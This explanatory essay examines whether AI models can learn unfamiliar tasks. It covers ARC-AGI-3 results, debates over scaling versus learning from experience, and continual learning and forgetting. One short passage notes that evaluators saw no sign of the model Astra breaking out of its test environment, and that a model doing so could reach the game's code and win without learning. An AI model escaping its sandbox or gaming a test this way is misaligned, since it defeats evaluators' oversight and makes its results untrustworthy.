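If a company did train Astra on many similar games, Astra would be in a similar position to AdA, which had practised in XLand before its tests there. Astra could have learned useful habits from practice, such as trying each key once and noting which shapes moved. It couldn't have learned the rules and goal of a private game that way, so unless those games leaked, it still worked them out while playing. But such practice may not help with other kinds of task, as AdA's failure with the tool showed. Targeted training would therefore not undermine Astra's success on the private games, but it would make that success weaker evidence that Astra can learn other kinds of task.

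Google and Anthropic both passed 97% within about ten weeks of Astra's result. That could mean that general progress had made several companies' models good enough, or that the companies had all prepared for the same well-known test.

Games in other formats are more informative. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Practice on ARC-AGI-3 would hardly have helped with that. But the game is a sequel, and the model may have read a great deal about the original. The model also did not have to discover the goal on its own, since commercial games include instructions for new players.

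ARC Prize also reports seeing no sign of Astra trying to break out of its test environment. A model that broke out and reached the game's code could win without learning from play.

### What the score leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason at any length and reject any number of possible moves before each action without losing points. The score therefore measures how efficiently a player uses its observations, but not how much reasoning this takes.

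The score also doesn't account for earlier training. Unlike Chollet's formula, ARC-AGI-3 has no term for priors, and relies instead on games that need only core knowledge. A model trained on descriptions of thousands of games may still predict the kinds of rules in a new game better than most testers can. ARC Prize's testing policy sets no limit on pretraining compute for open-source systems submitted for verification.

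ARC Prize reports the cost of running a model. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. A human tester received roughly $18 to $21 for each game solved, counting a ninth of the session fee and the $5 bonus. Astra cost about seventeen times as much per game, even though it needed fewer moves. All eight runs in the table above cost more than the testing policy's limit of $10,000 per run.

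ARC Prize also compares energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the energy for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent at ordinary electricity prices. Comparing that figure with Astra's bill is less useful, because retail prices for AI models cover hardware, staff and profit as well as electricity.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 also don't advance until the player acts, so a good result may not carry over to tasks that need quick reactions. GPT-5.6 Sol struggled with such tasks in Luo and colleagues' comparison.

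What a model learns in one game doesn't help it in the next, because its notes and preserved reasoning last for a single game and its weights don't change. Astra therefore began its 55th game no better prepared than its first. Human testers played about nine games in a session and could have become familiar with the games' style. The models' lack of carryover hardly matters for whether a system can learn a new task, but Burnell and colleagues also want a general system to retain what it learns, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

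ARC Prize said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and repeated this when Astra achieved one. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra met the standard of efficiency, measured in actions, for one family of small games. These games have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single well-chosen experiment can establish a rule. In tennis or in running a shop, the same action can work one day and fail the next, and the learner may have to decide what counts as success.

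## Whether broader training and larger models can replace learning new tasks

A system trained on almost everything people might ask of it would seldom need to learn a new task. Enough training might also make it good at learning new tasks. People who expect larger models and broader training to lead to AGI have relied on both ideas, which need different evidence.

### What de Freitas meant by scale

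De Freitas wrote "The Game is Over!", but his full thread, printed by The Next Web, also lists what he thought researchers still had to do. Models had to become bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, with "smarter memory", more types of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA". The list ends with "on/offline", which presumably means learning from live interaction as well as from recordings. He said that solving these problems would deliver AGI, and gave S4, a type of network designed for very long sequences, as an example of useful research. He saw no need for philosophy about symbols, because he thought large networks could already create and manipulate them.

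Much of this list addresses Gato's limits. Gato could process only a third of a second of a robot's work at a time, and it learned only from recordings. Even Marcus accepted that de Freitas knew size alone wouldn't be enough. But the claim that only scale is missing is harder to test if scale includes better memory, new data and live learning, because almost any success with a neural network would then seem to confirm it.

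The Gato paper has a more careful version. Reed and colleagues expected a general agent to come from more data, more computing, larger networks and training that gradually broadened "towards covering any task, behavior and embodiment of interest". (An embodiment is a body, such as a particular robot arm.) They didn't expect it to excel at every imaginable task, so it would also have to adapt to new ones with little extra data. They wanted this partly because a robotics lab that changes its hardware has to collect new data and retrain, which is much less trouble if the agent learns from a few examples.

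Both the thread and the paper appeal to Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are eventually the most effective by a large margin. Researchers who build their own knowledge into a system get results sooner, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and general methods overtake those systems within a few years. Sutton also argued that because the world is endlessly complex, developers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

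The case for scale therefore contains two claims. The first is that training can cover every task that matters, so the 605th task Greene worried about would already be in the data. The second is that large and varied training produces a system that can learn that task when it comes up. Sutton's essay fits the second claim better, since it recommends building systems that can find things out.

### How far a list of tasks can reach

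Nobody knows how many tasks people might give a general system or how often each would come up. As an invented example, suppose there are a million tasks and they follow Zipf's law, a pattern that word frequencies roughly follow. The second most common task then comes up half as often as the most common one, the third comes up a third as often, and so on. If developers train a system on the k most common tasks, the share of requests they cover is

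C(k) = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000).

The bottom of the fraction is about 14.39. For k = 1,000 the top is about 7.49, which gives 52%.

| Tasks in training | Share of requests covered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each step adds 16 percentage points, but the first step takes 9,000 more tasks and the last takes 900,000.

A system that covers 84% of single requests could be very useful, but it would do worse at jobs that combine several tasks. If a job consists of ten tasks drawn independently from the list, the chance that training covered all ten is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%. Real jobs group related tasks, so the chance would be higher for a job the developers had prepared for and lower for one they had overlooked.

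These numbers depend heavily on the assumed frequencies. If the task in place r came up in proportion to 1/r² instead of 1/r, the most common thousand would cover 99.9% of requests. If it came up in proportion to 1/√r, even the most common 100,000 would cover only 32%. Coverage also depends on the total number of tasks. With a billion tasks and the original 1/r rule, the most common 100,000 would cover 57%. Covering everything in training is therefore a good plan only if a fairly short list of tasks makes up nearly all the work.

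Training on some tasks can help with others, which supports the case for scale, but results on new games show that this help is uneven. NitroGen's pretraining helped much more with fighting in a new game than with what was specific to that game. In the invented example, a system that had trained on the 100,000 most common tasks and could do half of the remaining requests without further training would cover 92% of requests. But if rare tasks tend to have little in common with others, training will help least with the tasks it left out.

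Some further evidence comes from language models, which companies have trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers are easy to check. Some people hoped that the resulting skill would spread to work that is hard to check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) quotes a senior staff member at an AI company who thought experience had basically ruled this out. It also argues that if Anthropic's newer models turned out to work well autonomously, that would be because Anthropic had trained them specifically on autonomous tasks.

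Opinion about AI progress changed sharply soon afterwards. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin called his earlier piece perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. He may still have been right about the cause, because progress can be fast without much transfer if developers quickly train models on one kind of work after another. The view of one unnamed employee is weak evidence either way.

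### Making the missing data

Developers can also produce data for tasks that the training doesn't cover. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by trial and error while a program checked its steps.

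*Will scaling work*, a dialogue between a believer in scaling and a sceptic, treats the shortage of text as the main obstacle. The sceptic doubts that models can generate enough good data for their own training. The believer answers that running out of text wouldn't show that the method is wrong, since a larger internet might have been enough to produce a human-level mind. That is a fair defence of the method, but developers would still lack the data they need.

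Sutton now rejects artificial data altogether, calling it "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with the two founders of the company Oak Lab. Javed argues that somebody has to decide which artificial data are worth training on, and asks who would produce them if the AI companies' engineers all went on holiday. He says engineers could simulate 50 universes without helping a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, unless an expert had first worked out what such a drone needs to practise.

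The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that large teams had to build those simulators, find where they differed from real roads and correct them. This is a good answer for simulators that people write by hand, but it is weaker where machines do more of the work, as in SIMA 2's self-improvement loop and Game2Player. People still set up both systems, but they didn't have to understand each task first.

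Silver and Sutton object that any fixed procedure for generating data will fall behind as the agent improves, so the data must come from the agent's own interaction with an environment. AlphaProof's proofs meet this condition because a better prover attempts harder theorems. The automatic curriculum that kept AdA practising at the edge of its ability also meets it, but only inside one simulator.

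### Tasks that do not exist yet

Some tasks can't be in the training data because nobody has thought of them yet. A company may adopt new software next month, or a government may change a tax form. Developers can add the task to the training data once it exists, but people will want help with it before the model is retrained. If a developer retrained its model every six months and new tasks appeared at random times, the next round of training would begin an average of three months after a task appeared. Other tasks exist in only one place, such as an office with its own way of keeping records, and might never be included in a general training run.

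Sutton and Javed generalise this into the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton's example is that he cares what the person interviewing him is thinking, which he could not learn from any artificial data.

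The example supports the view that an agent must learn, but it doesn't show what kind of learning the agent needs. Sutton could find out what the interviewer thinks by asking, and a language model can use the answer to such a question without changing its weights. Either way, the coverage claim fails for new tasks, so the argument for scale depends on the second claim.

### How varied training can produce a learner

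In *Scaling hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern makes a strong form of the second claim. Internet text contains a huge variety of difficult problems, and he argues that training on it is enough to make a network learn how to learn, even though nobody designed GPT models to do that. A network trained on many tasks also picks up useful priors, so it needs fewer examples to learn the next one.

Coin tosses show how this could work. Suppose a network trains on millions of short records, each from a different coin, and has to predict the next toss. The coins' biases are spread evenly, from coins that always land tails to coins that always land heads. If a coin has landed heads h times in n tosses, the best prediction is

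P(heads) = (h + 1) / (n + 2).

After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the rule gives a 9/12, or 75%, chance of heads. Training rewards accurate predictions, so it pushes the network towards this rule, and a network that has learned it can adapt to a new coin without changing its weights. This ability depends on the training coins. If nearly all of them had been close to fair, the best prediction after the same 10 tosses might be only 51%, and the network would adapt very slowly to a heavily biased coin.

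Games are much more complicated than coins, but some of the experiments fit this account. AdA adapted better after training on a larger pool of tasks. Laskin and colleagues' transformer mostly failed to learn from its own attempts when it had trained only on expert play. Variety seems to help if the training rewards a network for using what it has just observed, but training on more recordings like Gato's may not do that.

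The limits also fit, since AdA failed at the tool task, which had almost no counterpart in its training.

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from under 1% to nearly 100% is the strongest evidence for the second claim, because the best systems still rely on large-scale training. But Opus 4.6 was a large model with very broad training when it scored below 1%, so size and breadth alone weren't sufficient. Part of the later gain came from harnesses that let a model remember more. De Freitas could count this in his favour because he had asked for smarter memory, but it doesn't support the view that a larger network alone would close the gap.

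The scores show that a system can acquire much of this ability through training, without designers building in a theory of how games work. They don't separate the effects of larger models, broader data, more reinforcement learning and practice on similar games.

### The objections of 2022

Marcus thought Sutton was nearly right about the past but wrong to assume the pattern would continue. He argued that a strategy that works on some problems won't necessarily work on the rest. He pointed out that web browsers and spreadsheets still depend on knowledge that programmers wrote in by hand. His best example is Flash Fill, a spreadsheet feature that learns from a single example how to transform text and uses classical programming instead of large amounts of data.

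Flash Fill passes a little-data test within a narrow field. It can learn from one example because its designers limited it to the kinds of edit people commonly make, which is the sort of strong prior that the no-free-lunch theorems imply is necessary. The same prior would be useless in the platform game. Flash Fill therefore shows that fast learning doesn't require big data, but not how to achieve it across many fields without big data.

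Marcus's other complaint was that the systems made bizarre mistakes. The image generator DALL-E 2 could paint an astronaut on a horse but struggled to put a red cube on top of a blue one. This objection is about reliability rather than learning, since a system might learn new tasks quickly and still make strange errors in them.

Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist at DeepMind, was more cautious. "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind* (2022). He saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would produce human-level generalisation, and was glad DeepMind was working in several directions. He was right about Gato, since its scaling curve measured performance on tasks it had trained on, but his remark left open what other systems might show.

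O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* distinguishes two ways in which Gato could fall short. It might be a false summit, meaning that general intelligence lies further along the same route, or a local maximum, meaning that changes to the approach would only make it worse and researchers would have to start again with a different one. Today's leading models still process sequences of tokens and begin with very broad training, which favours the false summit, although developers have also added a good deal of reinforcement learning and memory.

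In his follow-up, *What game over for the latest paradigm*, Marcus conceded that belief in scaling remained popular partly because larger models kept doing more impressive things. But he maintained his criticism in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, written just after the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, where he declared that scaling had failed as a route to AGI. He listed reliability, reasoning, factual accuracy and generalisation as continuing problems. He wants researchers to work on models of the world, on causes and effects, and on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

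He published this before the 2026 results on unfamiliar games. Those results count against a general claim that such models can't learn anything new, but they don't settle the argument over symbols. The shorthand Astra invented supports de Freitas's remark that large networks can create their own symbols. But some of the specialised harnesses let a model write and run code, and a neural network that uses a program like this is arguably neurosymbolic.

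### Learning from experience

Supporters of scaling still cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but he has become one of their best-known critics. Silver and Sutton argue that human data can make a system competent at many tasks but are unlikely to take it beyond human ability in important fields. They reason that most high-quality data are already in use or soon will be, and that no human data contain discoveries people haven't yet made. For example, a model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. To do better, it would have to make predictions, test them and revise its explanation.

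They call for agents that learn from "experience", which would differ from today's systems in four ways:

- An agent would live through one long stream of events instead of many short conversations.
- It would act on the world and observe it directly, as well as exchanging text with people.
- Its rewards would come from the results of its actions. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's sleep and heart rate instead of an expert's opinion of its advice.
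- It would plan with its own predictions of what its actions will do, and might learn ways of reasoning that don't imitate human thought.

Silver and Sutton want to combine the breadth of language models with reinforcement learning's capacity for discovery. They don't claim that reinforcement learning alone was enough in the past. The game-playing systems of the 2010s discovered new strategies but never moved beyond simulators with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Language models gained breadth but, in Silver and Sutton's view, lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves.

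Sutton goes further in *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that imitating people gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed. He said that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and has no goal that would make its words right or wrong. He doesn't think a model can have a prior, which is a first guess about the truth, without some test of truth. He also said that a language model is never surprised, meaning that unexpected events don't cause it to change.

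Patel replied that models notice mistakes while they reason and switch to another approach, and that the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad did have the goal of solving the problem. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case because its rules are known and the system only has to work out what follows from them, whereas the consequences of actions in the real world have to be learned.

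ARC-AGI-3 weakens this answer, because the models had to discover the rules of its games. When a model presses a key, sees something unexpected and revises its description of the game, it has changed its behaviour because of what happened. Sutton can still say that its weights have not changed. But a footnote in his paper with Silver states that learning by trial and error may work by any means, including adaptation in context.

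In the Oak Lab interview, Sutton also said that no system learns a model of its world and then plans with it, but EfficientZero did this for Atari games in 2021. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions, the concepts they use to describe the world. That version is easier to defend, though Astra's shorthand looks like at least a small exception.

Javed and Sutton disagree with the large AI companies mainly because the companies stop the learning when they release a model. Javed doesn't object to any amount of pretraining, and Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should work together, although in practice researchers who valued one have tended to neglect the other.

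### Where a lesson goes when the session ends

What a language model learns in a session disappears with its context unless something stores it. Patel's interview begins with his own best statement of Sutton's position, which is that language models can't learn on the job and, however much they are scaled, will need a new design that lets them keep learning. Patel thinks language models could be the foundation for such a system. But he accepts that they lack this ability, and found it striking that AI can solve hard mathematical problems, which almost no animal can do, while lacking a kind of learning that every mammal has.

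Others in the industry agree about the gap. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named continual learning as one of three missing pieces for AGI in an interview that Stellar Moments summarises. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin of the company Engram say that AI is held back more by its memory and continual learning than by its raw intelligence. They want to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model knows a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years.

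The simplest alternative is to keep everything in a very long context. An assistant that reads and writes 50,000 tokens each working day would fill a million-token context in 20 days. Over a year of 250 working days, it would process 12.5 million tokens and have to drop or summarise at least 92% of them. Larger contexts would delay the problem. A model also has to make good use of its context, and the 2024 models that Ruoss and colleagues tested often gained nothing from extra demonstrations.

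Written notes take up much less room, and a program can save them when a session ends and put them into the context of the next one. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a LessWrong post critical of Sutton, agrees that continual learning matters but argues that it can be a property of the whole system, even if the language model inside never changes. In Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning* (2026), Oriol Vinyals, one of Gato's developers and now a leader of Google's Gemini project, argues that developers need to improve the model and the software around it together, and that models will eventually write that software themselves.

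In Wang and colleagues' 2025 Minesweeper experiment, an agent that learned the game only through its notes came fairly close to the performance of one whose weights were trained on it. Bedi's 2026 ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that notes can even transfer from one model to another.

Both experiments involved small games with clear rules, but some knowledge is much harder to write down. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. Instructions could not have replaced that practice. Similarly, a note could have specified which block the untrained network should pick up to stack blue on green, but not how to place it.

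### Why new training can damage old skills

If a system can't store a skill in notes, it has to change its weights, which risks *catastrophic forgetting*. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so an update that improves its performance on one task can ruin its performance on another.

A network with only two weights is enough to show it. Suppose it predicts how many points an object in a game is worth by adding one weight if the object is round and another if it is red. The first weight is 1 and the second is 0, so it correctly predicts that a plain round object is worth 1 point. Then it meets an object that is both round and red and turns out to be worth 3 points. It had predicted 1, so its error is 2. The standard update for each weight that took part in the prediction is

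new weight = old weight + step size × error.

With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 2 and 1. The network now gets the new object right, since 2 + 1 = 3, but it wrongly predicts 2 points for a plain round object, which it got right before.

Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable", and the first part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size. In the example, a step size of 0 for "round" and 1 for "red" would leave the weights at 1 and 2, making both predictions right. It is hard to know which weights to protect, so Sutton and Javed want the network to learn its step sizes during training. Javed therefore doesn't think their method would work on an existing language model, and a developer would have to train a new one from the start.

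The second part of the cure addresses a separate problem: a network can lose its ability to learn. Ordinary training starts from random weights, and Sutton says it gradually uses up the variety they provide. His group's algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding small parts with new random weights, and training then determines which of them are useful. Sutton, who has just founded a company to pursue this goal, hopes that combining the two ideas will produce much better continual learning within the next couple of years.

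Developers can already limit forgetting in a cruder way by mixing old training data with the new, as the RoboCat and SIMA 2 teams did. They then have to store the old data and pay to process it again.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates the model that suggests a programmer's next lines. As Javed understands it, the company collects data from many users and makes one large update, which does less damage than learning from one example at a time. He counts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others. A robot in somebody's kitchen would have only one stream of experience to learn from, like a person learning a new job.

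ARC-AGI-3 could help show how much a model can learn by keeping notes. If a model kept its notes from one game to the next, researchers could compare the number of actions it needed in the first ten games with the number in the last ten. They could shuffle the order between runs so that easier games didn't distort the result.
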